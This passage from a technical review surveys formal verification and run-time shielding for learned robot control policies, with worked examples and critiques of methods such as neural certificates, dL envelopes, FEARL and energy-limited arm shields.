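For most learned policies, nobody knows a formula for B or V. Engineers can train a second network to act as the certificate. The program samples states, simulates one step from each, and penalises violations. For a Lyapunov function, the penalty could be the average of

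max(0, V(x') − V(x) + m),

where m is a small required decrease.

Even if this loss reaches zero on 10,000 samples, the certificate remains unproven because the condition may fail between them. The zero-failure limit from testing doesn't apply either, because training fitted the network to those same samples. If a robot can leave the supposedly invariant set at even one state, the certificate guarantees nothing about the rest of the run. Manganaris and colleagues add that the certificate network may be too limited to represent any valid certificate.

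Counterexample-guided synthesis adds a solver to the training loop:

1. Train a candidate certificate on the current samples.
2. Ask a solver for any state in the region that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

In the wall example, suppose the candidate certificates are sets of the form d > c. For c = 0.5, the solver could return d = 0.52 as a counterexample, because the next distance is 0.494, which is outside the set. Every c above zero has such a counterexample, and c = 0 has none. A learner that halves c each time will never reach zero, so the loop can run forever even though a valid certificate exists. Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

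The solver has to handle the certificate, the policy and the motion together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the decrease in the certificate, V(x) − V(x'), as one chain of elementary operations and passes the whole chain to α,β-CROWN, which won the network verification competition. Its branch-and-bound search can process tens of thousands of pieces of the region at once. Because V cannot decrease at the target itself, the check includes a small tolerance, which leaves a tiny neighbourhood of the target unproved.

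Li and colleagues argue that this approach scales better than general-purpose solvers, which have limited earlier work. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the choice of network in this field depends heavily on what the verifier can handle, and several earlier projects used networks of only two layers. The paper also explains that disturbances make the task harder because V must then decrease for every disturbance the model allows.

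### Deriving the network's requirement from a proof about motion

Engineers can start with a proof about the robot's motion and derive from it what the network has to do, instead of training a certificate. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for such proofs. Its programs combine instantaneous decisions with differential equations for continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step of a dL proof, though people often have to supply key ideas such as the invariant.

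Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce dL with a car that has to stay on one side of a point, which is the wall example with the direction of v reversed. In the wall's terms, the program has two parts:

- Control: choose any speed v for which d − T × v > 0.
- Motion: let d fall at rate v for at most T seconds.

The safety claim is

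T > 0 ∧ d > 0 ⇒ [(control; motion)*] d > 0.

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof uses d > 0 as the invariant.

The control part is called a control envelope because it allows every speed that is safe until the next decision, so the proof covers a family of policies. The proof also holds for every positive T and for decisions at irregular intervals, as long as they are never more than T seconds apart. The policy v = 0.5d stays within the envelope whenever T is below 2 s, so this robot would remain safe in the model even if its computer were almost 20 times slower than planned.

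A method called VerSAILLE links the envelope to a trained network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove that the closed loop is safe for unlimited time if the network's action stays within the envelope in every state of the invariant. For the wall, the verifier has to look for a distance d with

d > 0 ∧ d − T × N(d) ≤ 0,

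where N(d) is the speed the network chooses. UNSAT means that the robot never hits the wall in the model. This is a one-step query like those for the TurtleBot, but both of its conditions come from a proof about the motion, which would fail if they left a gap like the one at flat walls.

Realistic envelopes are more complicated, partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built the Mosaic algorithm, which encloses the nonlinear conditions in linear pieces, gives those to a standard verifier, and checks any resulting counterexample regions against the exact conditions.

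They tested the method on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU neurons. For an intruder in level flight, they examined eight networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice. They proved two safe in about 20 minutes each and found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions in each of the other six. In one of these cases, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The proofs ignore the advice "clear of conflict". When they sampled encounters with climbing or descending intruders, they found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe for level flight. The proofs still cover altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, whereas tools in the ARCH competition, on a similar problem with smaller networks, follow ten one-second steps from a band of altitudes 4 feet wide.

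A network can violate the envelope and still be safe, because an envelope may exclude some safe actions. It can also fail because its training environment differed from the proof's model. Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope for driving in a single highway lane and used it to examine two RL-trained networks. They found many counterexamples, as well as inconsistencies between the written specification and the training simulator.

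Differential game logic extends dL with an opponent. If the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the robot, the opponent chooses the person's speed within stated limits, and the robot's choice has to be safe for every speed within them. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch uses this logic to connect proof and training in one cycle. Engineers first write a partial specification, and synthesis tools or an analysis of the network fill in which actions are safe in which situations. The theorem prover checks the completed envelope, which also supplies part of the reward. After training, a verifier checks the network against the envelope, and counterexamples lead to more training.

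In the wall example, the reward could include the margin d − T × v. A robot 5 cm from the wall that chooses 0.6 m/s with T = 0.1 s has a margin of −1 cm. Training can penalise this choice before any collision, whereas the TurtleBot's reward depended on the collision itself. Mitsch presents this as a sketch without experiments, which leaves open how much the cycle reduces violations or training time.

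After retraining, the proof about the motion remains valid and only the network query has to run again. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, considers proofs before deployment infeasible for many driving tasks because they would require specifying every traffic situation in advance.

### Finite abstractions, and how the methods compare

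Model checking is an older approach that works on a finite graph. Engineers divide the state space into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if any motion could lead there. A program then explores every path through the graph. It can check any LTL formula, including "visit both offices again and again", which reachable sets and certificates normally can't express.

The cells add an over-approximation of their own. With cells 10 cm wide, a robot that starts between 1.0 and 1.1 m from the wall may still be in the same cell after one step, so the graph has an arrow from that cell to itself. The model checker must allow for a robot that stays there forever, so it can't prove that the robot ever gets within 0.5 m of the wall. Cells 2 cm wide solve this problem, but a model with 100 cells for each of four variables has 100 million cells in total. Manganaris and colleagues report that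 this growth and the difficulty of building a faithful finite model have made the approach less popular for learned policies.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability has the same difficulty with grids. It works backwards from collisions to find all the states from which the worst disturbance could cause one. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solution without a grid, but the approximation needs a separate check before it counts as a proof.

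| Method | Model needed | Size | Time covered | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | finite graph that includes every possible motion | few variables | unlimited | any LTL formula |
| Reachable sets | accurate equations of motion, a bounded starting set | up to 12 variables in ARCH 2026 | fixed, usually seconds | avoids or reaches a region |
| Certificates | equations of motion for the final check | mostly small networks and few variables | unlimited | stays in a safe set, or approaches a target |
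| dL envelope plus network check | equations of motion and a proved envelope | 3 inputs and 270 neurons for the aircraft | unlimited | the network keeps the model safe |

Manganaris and colleagues say an advantage of certificates is that they don't require an explicit model. This is true of training, which can use recorded steps. But a proof needs either equations or guaranteed bounds on the motion, because it has to establish the next value of V or B for every state in the region, including unrecorded ones.

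Small differences in those equations can reverse the verification result. In one ARCH competition benchmark, a network must bring a pendulum into a range of angles within half a second and keep it there until one second has passed. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a network that updates its output every 0.05 s, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it succeeds. The tool immrax supports only networks that update continuously. Under that assumption, the same network controlling the same pendulum misses the range, as a single simulated run shows.

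## Checking and replacing actions at run time

A policy that fails formal verification can still be useful. Six of the eight aircraft networks violated their envelope in some states, but a program called a shield can check each action against the envelope just before the aircraft or robot carries it out, and replace the action if it is unsafe. Krasowski favours such run-time checks for autonomous vehicles because they only have to assess the current situation.

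### How a shield chooses an action

At every decision, a shield goes through the same steps:

1. Receive the policy's proposed action and the current sensor readings.
2. Test the action against the safety condition.
3. If the action passes, send it to the motors unchanged.
4. If it fails, send a safe action instead.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, can speed up or brake at up to 0.5 m/s², and chooses a new action every 0.1 s. At speed v, it needs v² metres to stop. The shield therefore requires the distance to the wall to be greater than v² after the next step. The robot is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s when the policy proposes full acceleration. One step later it would be 1.0975 m away but need 1.1025 m to stop, so the shield rejects the action.

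The replacement for an unsafe action depends on the kind of shield. A discrete shield picks from a finite list. If the list is "accelerate", "hold speed" and "brake", holding speed passes because it leaves 1.1 m and the robot needs 1 m. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version from 2018 that turns an LTL formula into an automaton. The policy ranks several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The time needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, which restricts the method to small, finite models. A related technique, action masking, removes unsafe actions from the list before the policy chooses.

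A minimal-change filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposal. Here, that is an acceleration of about 0.47 m/s² instead of 0.5. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, and require

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

The safety margin h may therefore shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. For a robot that sets its speed directly and must stay at least 0.3 m from the wall, h = d − 0.3, and the rule becomes v ≤ α × (d − 0.3). With α = 0.5, the highest permitted speed equals that of the earlier wall policy that kept its distance. Other filters use model predictive control to plan several steps ahead, and each plan must end in a set of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. If the filter can't find a new plan, the robot continues with the last one.

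The simplest option is to switch to a backup controller, which in this example brakes at 0.5 m/s² until the policy's proposed actions pass the test again. This needs no search. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute all the safe actions.

### Why a safe action must always remain

A shield that only checks whether the next step ends in a collision can approve an action when a collision is already unavoidable. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s towards a wall half a metre away would pass the check, because one step covers about 10 cm, but it needs a metre to stop.

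The condition d > v² prevents this. One step of full braking reduces both d and v² by 0.1v − 0.0025, so the set d > v² is invariant under braking, which remains a safe option until the robot stops. All the methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey start in a state that has a verified action and allow only actions that lead to states that also have one. The argument holds only if the model includes everything the real robot might do.

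When a shield must enforce several requirements at once, it is hard to tell whether a safe action always exists. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver to check this before deployment. The set of requirements is realizable if, for every possible combination of observation and shield memory, some action satisfies all of them.

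The simulated robot has 23 lidar beams and chooses a rotation and a forward or backward movement. One group of rules prevents collisions. For example, the robot may not turn right if any beam reads less than a threshold calculated from the robot's shape and its largest turn. Another rule stops the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. To apply this rule to continuous values, the shield divides the possible actions into cells and records which cells the robot has used.

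The team ran 500 episodes for each of several memory lengths and numbers of cells. With three cells and a memory of 100 actions, the shield found no permitted action in 336 episodes. With 30 cells and the same memory, it always found one, but the solver showed that the requirements for this setting are unrealizable. This is probably because 100 remembered actions can block all 30 cells, whereas a memory of 13 can block at most 13. The zero-failure bound for 500 episodes without a failure is 0.6%, so the tests alone could easily have missed the problem.

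The check can also be stricter than necessary. It covers every state in the model, including some that a shielded robot would never reach.

### What a shield costs

A robot that avoids collisions can still fail to reach its target. When Kim and colleagues removed a trained policy's lidar readings, the robot collided in 78% of episodes and succeeded in 22%. With the collision rules, it no longer collided, but it succeeded in only 40% of episodes. It ran out of time in the rest, often while moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. The rule against repetition raised success to 47%, and choosing the safe turn closest to the policy's proposal raised it to 69%. In these last two versions, about 1% of episodes ended in a collision, which the team attributes to obstacles that the lidar missed.

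Success rates drop much less for better policies. One fully trained policy succeeded in 87% of episodes with or without the collision rules, and in 92% with the complete shield.

Replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one isn't always best for the task. Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with different safeguards on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. None of the safeguarded policies violated the safety condition, while some unprotected ones still did after training had converged. On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than replacing them with the closest safe ones. Subtracting reward for each intervention improved results further, presumably because the policy learned to propose safe actions itself.

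Shields also take computing time. In the Particle World study by Corsi and colleagues, a shield with 1,000 formulas multiplied the computing time of an episode by 31 to 40, though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. The baseline was a network of two 16-neuron layers, which takes very little time to run, so even 40 times as long may be fast enough for a slow robot. Kim and colleagues list computing a safe replacement action in real time as an open problem.

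### Certifying regions in advance

Verification-guided shielding, which Corsi and colleagues introduced in the same study, avoids most of these checks. It divides the policy's inputs into regions before deployment and switches the shield on only where the policy might act unsafely:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method, splits the input space and labels regions safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou tries to prove each region labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
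3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones.
4. A solver can describe the merged regions with a shorter formula.
5. While the robot runs, a program looks up the current input and calls the shield only if it lies in an unsafe region.

Clustering was necessary because Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and searching them all at every step would have cancelled much of the gain. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, which adds time but does not reduce safety. The team left the fourth step out of its measurements because it made the lookup slightly slower.

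| Range over five policies per task | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Steps with the selective shield on | 29% to 45% | 1.3% to 62% |
| Computing time with the selective shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The navigation policies used seven lidar beams, as the TurtleBot did, but could drive and turn at the same time. The benefit varied widely between policies. For one policy, the shield was on in 62% of steps, and the computing time fell only from 4.8 to 3.6 times that of the policy alone. For another, the shield was on in just 1.3% of steps, but the computing time was still 1.6 times that of the policy alone, probably because of the region lookup.

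The safety guarantee is weaker for mapless navigation than for Particle World. In Particle World, Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy to verify the safe regions. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step for mapless navigation to save time, so a small part of a region labelled safe may contain unsafe actions that no shield checks. They also acknowledge that the shield, like the policy, can't detect obstacles between lidar beams.

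### FEARL: verifying a small part of a large policy

In June 2026, Corsi and colleagues applied the same idea to policies far too large for any verifier. Their framework, FEARL, splits the policy into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller condenses camera images and a language instruction into a short list of numbers, the context vector. The safety module takes this vector and readings from simple sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the action.

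The safety module, which chooses the action, has two hidden layers of 32 units. In one version, the module has about 2,000 parameters, while the controller is built on SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 256 million. A verifier has to analyze only the module.

Each number in the context vector lies between −1 and 1, because the controller's last operation is tanh. The verification covers all such vectors, including any the controller produces when it mistakes a chair for the target. A typical rule is that the module must not choose "forward" when the three middle lidar beams read 0.2 m or less, whatever the context.

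At run time, the module's action goes straight to the motors if the input lies in a certified region. Otherwise, a shield checks the action. Corsi and colleagues tested the system on three simulated tasks: a simple two-dimensional playground, indoor navigation with a Stretch 2 (a wheeled robot with an arm), and outdoor navigation with a four-legged Unitree GO2.

| Task | Certified volume | Success, without → with shield | Violations, without → with shield | Actions replaced |
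|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The verifier needed 23 seconds for the playground and up to 55 minutes for the other tasks. These times are practical for a policy that includes a model of SmolVLA's size, and they are the strongest argument for the design. However, the rules can only cover what the simple sensors measure. A rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table would require the camera, and would therefore depend on the part that nobody can verify.

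The paper describes the performance losses as small, but the SmolVLA version's success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points. The paper doesn't analyze these failures. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so replacing 1.13% of actions can mean five or six replacements per episode, and one of them may be enough to start the robot moving back and forth.

Certified volume did not predict this loss of success. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified volume than the custom controller (91.2% against 78.9%), but its success rate fell over six times as much. Corsi and colleagues recommend certified volume as a development target, but their results suggest that engineers should also measure how often the robot enters the uncertified volume.

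The percentages can also make the results look better than they are. In the outdoor task, the rules apply only within 2 m of the boundary and for particular headings, so 75% of all positions and headings have no rule. The paper defines certified volume as a share of the whole input domain. If the 82.7% includes all of this unrestricted space, the verifier certified less than a third of the cases in which a rule applies.

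### What the violation bound is worth

FEARL's simulated certificates come from ε-ProVe, and the paper reports no second pass with Marabou. With 99.99% confidence, up to 0.5% of the certified region may therefore violate a rule while the shield is off. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound on how often this can happen:

violation rate ≤ ρ × D × certified volume.

Here ρ is the share of the certified region that may be unsafe, at most 0.5%. D is the maximum occupancy density, which measures how much more often the robot meets its most frequent inputs than it would if all inputs were equally frequent. The proof is that unsafe inputs fill at most a share ρ of the certified volume, so the robot meets them in at most a share D × ρ of its steps.

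For the custom indoor controller, the certified volume is 0.789. If the robot met all inputs equally often, D would be 1 and the bound 0.39% of steps. With D = 100, the bound is

0.005 × 100 × 0.789 = 0.39,

or 39% of steps.

A density D of 100 isn't extreme. The module has 23 inputs in this task, 11 from the lidar and 12 from the context. If the robot evenly used only 80% of each input's range, D would be about 170. Above about 250, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Strictly speaking, D is infinite here, because a beam that detects nothing within 3 m always reads exactly 3.0, and these common readings occupy no volume in the input space.

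The paper's bound on lost reward has the same weakness. It is the product of four factors, namely the number of steps, D, the uncertified volume and the maximum reward per episode. Even with D = 1, the bound for the indoor task is 500 × 1 × 0.211 × 1 = 105.5, although an episode's total reward can't exceed 1. Corsi and colleagues cite this bound to explain why shielding reduces performance only slightly, but it would allow a loss of any size.

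A second pass with Marabou could solve the first problem. If it proved every certified region, no input in those regions could produce a forbidden action, and both ρ and the violation bound for any finite D would be zero. Marabou did this for Particle World, where the policy had 8 inputs and layers half as wide, but it is not known whether it would finish for 23 or more inputs. Without such a proof, the absence of violations in simulation is a test result, subject to the zero-failure bound.

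### Eighteen episodes on a physical robot

Corsi and colleagues also ran FEARL on a physical Stretch 2, in a 2.5 × 1.8 m area with three goals marked on the floor. They didn't retrain the policy, which had learned a version of the indoor task without the overhead image. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached its goal in 11 episodes, but it collided in 5 (27.8%).

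The comparison is good evidence that the shield reduced collisions. If it had made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 collisions against 5 would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 15.3%, and the team would have needed about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. The equal success rates are weak evidence that the shield does not reduce task success, since 11 successes in 18 episodes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 83%.

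The certificate for this robot is weaker than those in simulation. The team reduced the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100 to keep the computation manageable, and reports that 77.1% of the input space is certified with ρ = 0.5% and 97.6% confidence. These figures are inconsistent, because if 0.5% of a box were unsafe, 100 random samples would miss the unsafe part 61% of the time. At 97.6% confidence, 100 safe samples support an upper limit of about 3.7% on the unsafe share, and only for a single box.

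The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, which the paper calls consistent with the uncertified volume of 22.9%. But the intervention rate also depends on how much time the robot spends in the uncertified part. It could range from zero, if the robot never went there, to far more than 7.8%, if it stayed there the whole time.

### Dependence on the sensors and on one-step rules

Proper calibration of the safety sensors isn't enough for the guarantee to carry over to the physical robot, because the software also changes the readings before they reach the shield. Corsi and colleagues give calibration as the only condition. The robot's lidar measures 1,080 distances in a full circle, about 540 of them in front. The software reduces the front distances to 11 values, 18° apart, each averaged over about five neighbouring beams and the last three to five scans.

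At a distance of 0.2 m, where the rules take effect, the gaps between these directions are about 6 cm wide. Averaging over time adds a delay, so at the simulated top speed of 0.25 m/s, a wall ahead can appear up to 5 cm farther away than it is. If the lidar gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance of 3 m, so a glass door that reflects no light back would count as free space. All these values lie within the range that the verification covers, and nothing in the certificate indicates that they are wrong.

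One easy improvement would be for the software to pass on the shortest distance in each 18° sector instead of an average near the sector's centre. The existing certificate would remain valid because it covers every combination of 11 distances up to 3 m. However, the robot might become more hesitant.

The rules restrict only the next action. The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. An obstacle within 0.2 m on either side rules out driving forward or turning toward that side. In a passage with obstacles within 0.2 m on both sides, every action breaks a rule. The indoor rules are therefore unrealizable in Kim and colleagues' sense, and none of them stops the robot from entering such a passage.

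Adding a "stop" action would give the robot a permitted choice in the passage. But stopping is safe only if nothing is moving towards the robot, and none of the five rules refers to moving obstacles. Krasowski and colleagues note that, in practice, specifications often leave out collisions that others cause and the robot cannot avoid.

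## Safety proofs for arms, contact and nearby people

The navigation shields can treat every contact as a failure. A robot that picks up a cup has to touch the cup, and often the table too, so its safety rules must separate intended from unintended contact. The strongest proofs for arms avoid this problem by covering how the arm moves through space and little of what the fingers do to the object.

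### What makes manipulation harder than driving

An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A finite abstraction that divides each variable into 100 intervals would need 10²⁸ cells. Any link can hit something, and a small error at the shoulder moves the rest of the arm. On a mobile robot the base adds more errors, and Groom and colleagues warn that noise in localisation, perception and actuation compounds. If the base's heading is off by 1°, a hand 0.8 m away misses its target by 1.4 cm.

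Contact changes the equations of motion abruptly. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025), which studies box pushing and sliding a tool through a maze, lists discontinuous dynamics, brief force peaks and complex energy exchange as the main difficulties. If a reachable set includes both states that are just in contact and states that are just short of it, the proof has to cover both cases from then on.

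The outcome also depends on properties the robot can't see. Suppose two fingers squeeze a 0.4 kg cup from opposite sides. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.9 newtons to hold it. If the cup is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.25, each finger needs 7.8 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A deformable object has no fixed shape to put in the model, and an object hidden behind the cup may be missing from it. The robot may also rely on an image classifier, which can be wrong, to determine whether the grasp succeeded.

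### Planning an arm motion that ends in a stop

RTD (reachability-based trajectory design) doesn't try to cover everything a policy might do. It checks one short motion at a time, before the robot carries it out. ARMOUR applies the same idea to arms and allows for uncertainty about their masses. Wan and colleagues classify both as per-trajectory checks, in contrast to certificates, which hold for all trajectories. The planner works as follows:

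1. Choose a motion from a family with a few adjustable parameters, such as one acceleration per joint. Every motion in the family ends with the arm at rest.
2. Enclose the volume that each link sweeps during the whole motion, and enlarge it by the greatest possible tracking error, the gap between planned and actual position.
3. Adjust the parameters until no swept volume overlaps an obstacle and every joint stays within its limits.
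4. Carry out the first part of the motion while planning the next one. If no new safe motion is ready in time, carry out the rest of the old one, which brings the arm to a stop.

Take a single link, 0.7 m long and 5 cm in radius, that starts at rest. It accelerates at k rad/s² for half a second and brakes at the same rate for another half second, so it turns by 0.25k radians and its tip travels 0.175k metres. A tracking error of up to 0.02 radians adds 1.4 cm at the tip. If an obstacle lies 22 cm from the tip's centre line along its path, the motion is safe when

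0.175k + 0.05 + 0.014 < 0.22,

so k must stay below about 0.89. An RL policy could propose k = 1.2, and the planner would reduce it.

The proof depends on the tracking error, which depends on the load. If the controller is tuned for an empty hand, the arm sags when it lifts a full jug. ARMOUR takes a range for each mass and uses a controller that adds enough torque to cover the worst case in that range. This bounds the tracking error, and the planner uses the bound to enlarge the swept volumes. The planner also checks that the motors can supply the torque. If the jug's mass is above the stated range, the bound no longer holds.

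The planner can bring the hand up to a cup, but it treats closing the fingers as a collision unless someone removes the cup from the list of obstacles. After the grasp, it has to treat the cup as part of the arm, with its own swept volume. Moving obstacles need further work. Thumm and Althoff (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* that an RL version, the reachability-based trajectory safeguard, was designed and tested only for static surroundings.

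### Stopping before a person can reach the arm

Thumm and Althoff's shield protects people by bounding where they could be. It measures the positions of a person's joints and assumes that none moves faster than 2 m/s. It then encloses each body part in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) that grows over time. Other capsules enclose the movement of the arm's links until the arm has stopped. The shield permits the next 4 ms of motion only if no human capsule touches a robot capsule before the arm comes to rest. Otherwise the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

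The required gap between the arm and a person shrinks quickly as the arm slows. Suppose a joint turns at 2 rad/s, can brake at 10 rad/s², and is 0.7 m from the robot's hand. Stopping takes 0.2 s, during which the hand travels 14 cm and a person could cover 40 cm. The gap must therefore be at least 54 cm, plus measurement error. At half the speed, it must be at least 24 cm, plus the same error.

The RL policy chooses new joint positions five times a second, while the shield checks the motion 250 times a second. If the shield checked only when the policy acts, it would have to allow for everything a nearby person could do in the next 200 ms.

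Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach random positions while a recorded person walked up to its table and worked there:

| Random goals, late in training | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a dangerous collision | about 20% | 0% |
| Episodes that reached the goal | about 65% | about 65% |

A large penalty for collisions did not improve the unshielded policy. In a second task, where the person blocked the shortest path, the unshielded policy still collided in about a quarter of episodes and never learned to go around the person. The shielded policy learned to do so, presumably because collisions no longer ended its training episodes early.

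About 25% of the shielded episodes with random goals ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the goal. Another 10% ended when the person walked into the stopped arm, which the specification allows. The simulated person was a single recording, shifted by up to 20 cm and started up to a second late, and could not react to the robot. The success rates therefore apply to a very narrow situation. The guarantee doesn't depend on that recording, but it requires accurate measurements, the 2 m/s limit and a controller that follows the planned path exactly.

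*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) tested the shield on a wider range of simulated tasks. Policies reached nearly 100% success at pick-and-place beside a person when they also earned reward for imitating a hand-written expert. None of the training methods produced a policy that could take an object from a person or stack blocks with one. The paper attributes these failures to complex manipulation and human movement, not the shield. It also mentions a successful deployment with real people, which *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes.

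Handovers require contact, so for those tasks the shield slows the arm to 5 mm/s before a possible touch instead of stopping it. At that speed, the arm takes 20 seconds to cover the last 10 cm.

### Allowing contact below an energy limit

A faster arm can still be safe if it carries too little energy to hurt anyone. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, changed the condition for each link and body part to

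no overlap ∨ kinetic energy < limit.

The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the robot's surface and whether the person could be clamped, for instance between the gripper and the table. The shield rules out clamping if the gap between them is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the table. Here are some of the limits, in joules:

| Contact | Person clamped | Person free to move |
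|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt surface | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hand, edge | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Hand, wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Chest, blunt surface | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Face, blunt surface | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The energy is ½ × m × v², where m is the effective mass of the arm at the point of contact. For the team's Schunk arm in one position, m was 4.26 kg. An edged gripper could approach a free hand at up to 0.42 m/s but a clamped hand at only 0.10 m/s. Blunt contact with the face would have to stay below 0.23 m/s.

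The table allows a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface because the two sets of limits are based on different kinds of harm. The blunt limits come from an ISO standard and largely reflect the onset of pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from studies of skin damage that used animal dew claws. The proof shows that the arm stays within these limits, so the safety it guarantees depends on the quality of the injury research behind them.

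To measure the cost in productivity, the team recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, then simulated an arm repeating a scripted pick-and-place motion around them. The percentages show how much of its motion the arm completed, compared with an arm that ignored people:

| Safety method, blunt gripper | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Stop just before contact is possible | 59.2% |
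| Energy limits, always assuming clamping | 82.3% |
| Energy limits with clamping check | 92.6% |

On the physical arm, the full method completed 93.7%, against 55.9% for stopping before contact. This shows that a tighter proof can recover most of the work lost with a cruder one. However, the arm followed a script, so the results don't show how an RL policy would perform with the shield.

Thumm and colleagues also let the arm hit a force sensor 100 times, with four gripper shapes and settings for five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. In another 145 impacts, the arm hit a pendulum and never transferred more energy than the limit allowed. The pendulum measures only the energy the arm passes on, which equals all of the arm's energy only if the impact is perfectly elastic and the two effective masses are equal. The result therefore does not by itself show that the arm's own energy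 stayed below the limit, although they take it as support for that claim. It is still useful because injuries depend on the energy that reaches the person.

Several assumptions matter for use near people:

- The person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, moving at the 1.6 m/s that the model allows, carries 0.77 J by itself, which is above the blunt limit for the hand.
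- The shield knows the position of every surface that could trap someone.
- The limits cover the first impact. A separate reaction has to release a clamped person, which took up to 100 ms in the tests.
- The base of the arm doesn't move. The team lists mobile manipulators as future work.

*ContactRL* (2025) describes a shield for a small UR3e arm that keeps kinetic energy below 0.30 J, and claims that this guarantees contact forces of at most 50 newtons. For a surface that behaves like a spring, the peak force is √(2 × stiffness × energy). With 0.30 J, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the surface gives way by at least 12 mm, which a forehead does not. The paper also uses a mass of 0.93 kg, which seems low for an arm plus gripper. A higher effective mass would mean more energy at the same speed. The energy condition may be a reasonable safeguard, but the 50-newton guarantee needs a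 stated limit on stiffness.

### Rules for grasping, releasing and pouring

None of these proofs covers what happens to the object. SafeManip, the set of temporal checks by Huang and colleagues, does, although it monitors recorded runs and proves nothing about future ones. It has ten formula templates in eight categories, which include:

| Category | Template |
|---|---|
| Grasp stability | G (grasped ⇒ (stable grasp U released)) |
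| Release stability | G (released ⇒ F settled) |
| Containment | G (transfer ⇒ F contained) |
| Access | G (reaching in ⇒ fixture open) |

Other templates forbid the robot from making unintended contact, or from touching clean objects after raw food until it has sanitised. The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of individual objects. A database links 262 kinds of objects and fixtures to 60 such properties, so a new kind of raw meat needs a database entry but no new formula.

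Some templates are weaker than their descriptions. The containment rule is supposed to ensure that "water stays in a cup", but its formula, "F contained", only requires the water to be in the cup at some moment after the transfer. A robot that fills the cup and then tips it over satisfies the formula. Adding G after F would require the water to stay there until the end of the run, but would also rule out drinking it during the run. Similarly, the release rule may accept a cup that rolls off the table and settles on the floor, depending on how the program defines "settled".

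The categories help explain how policies can complete a task unsafely. In the kitchen tasks, Huang and colleagues found that collisions and other bad contacts were about as frequent as unstable releases and starting an action in unsafe conditions, after dividing the counts by the number of occasions when each could occur. The raw counts had made bad contacts look like the main problem. Among the models, OpenVLA had the worst collision figures, while two related models, π0 and π0.5, had most trouble with containment.

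In the kitchen tasks, the violation rate per occasion rose from about 0.03 for single-step tasks to about 0.075 for long ones. A robot that must complete 20 steps therefore faces more occasions for a violation and is more likely to commit one each time. The tabletop tasks showed no such increase, but none of them was long.

### Hazards that only a camera can detect

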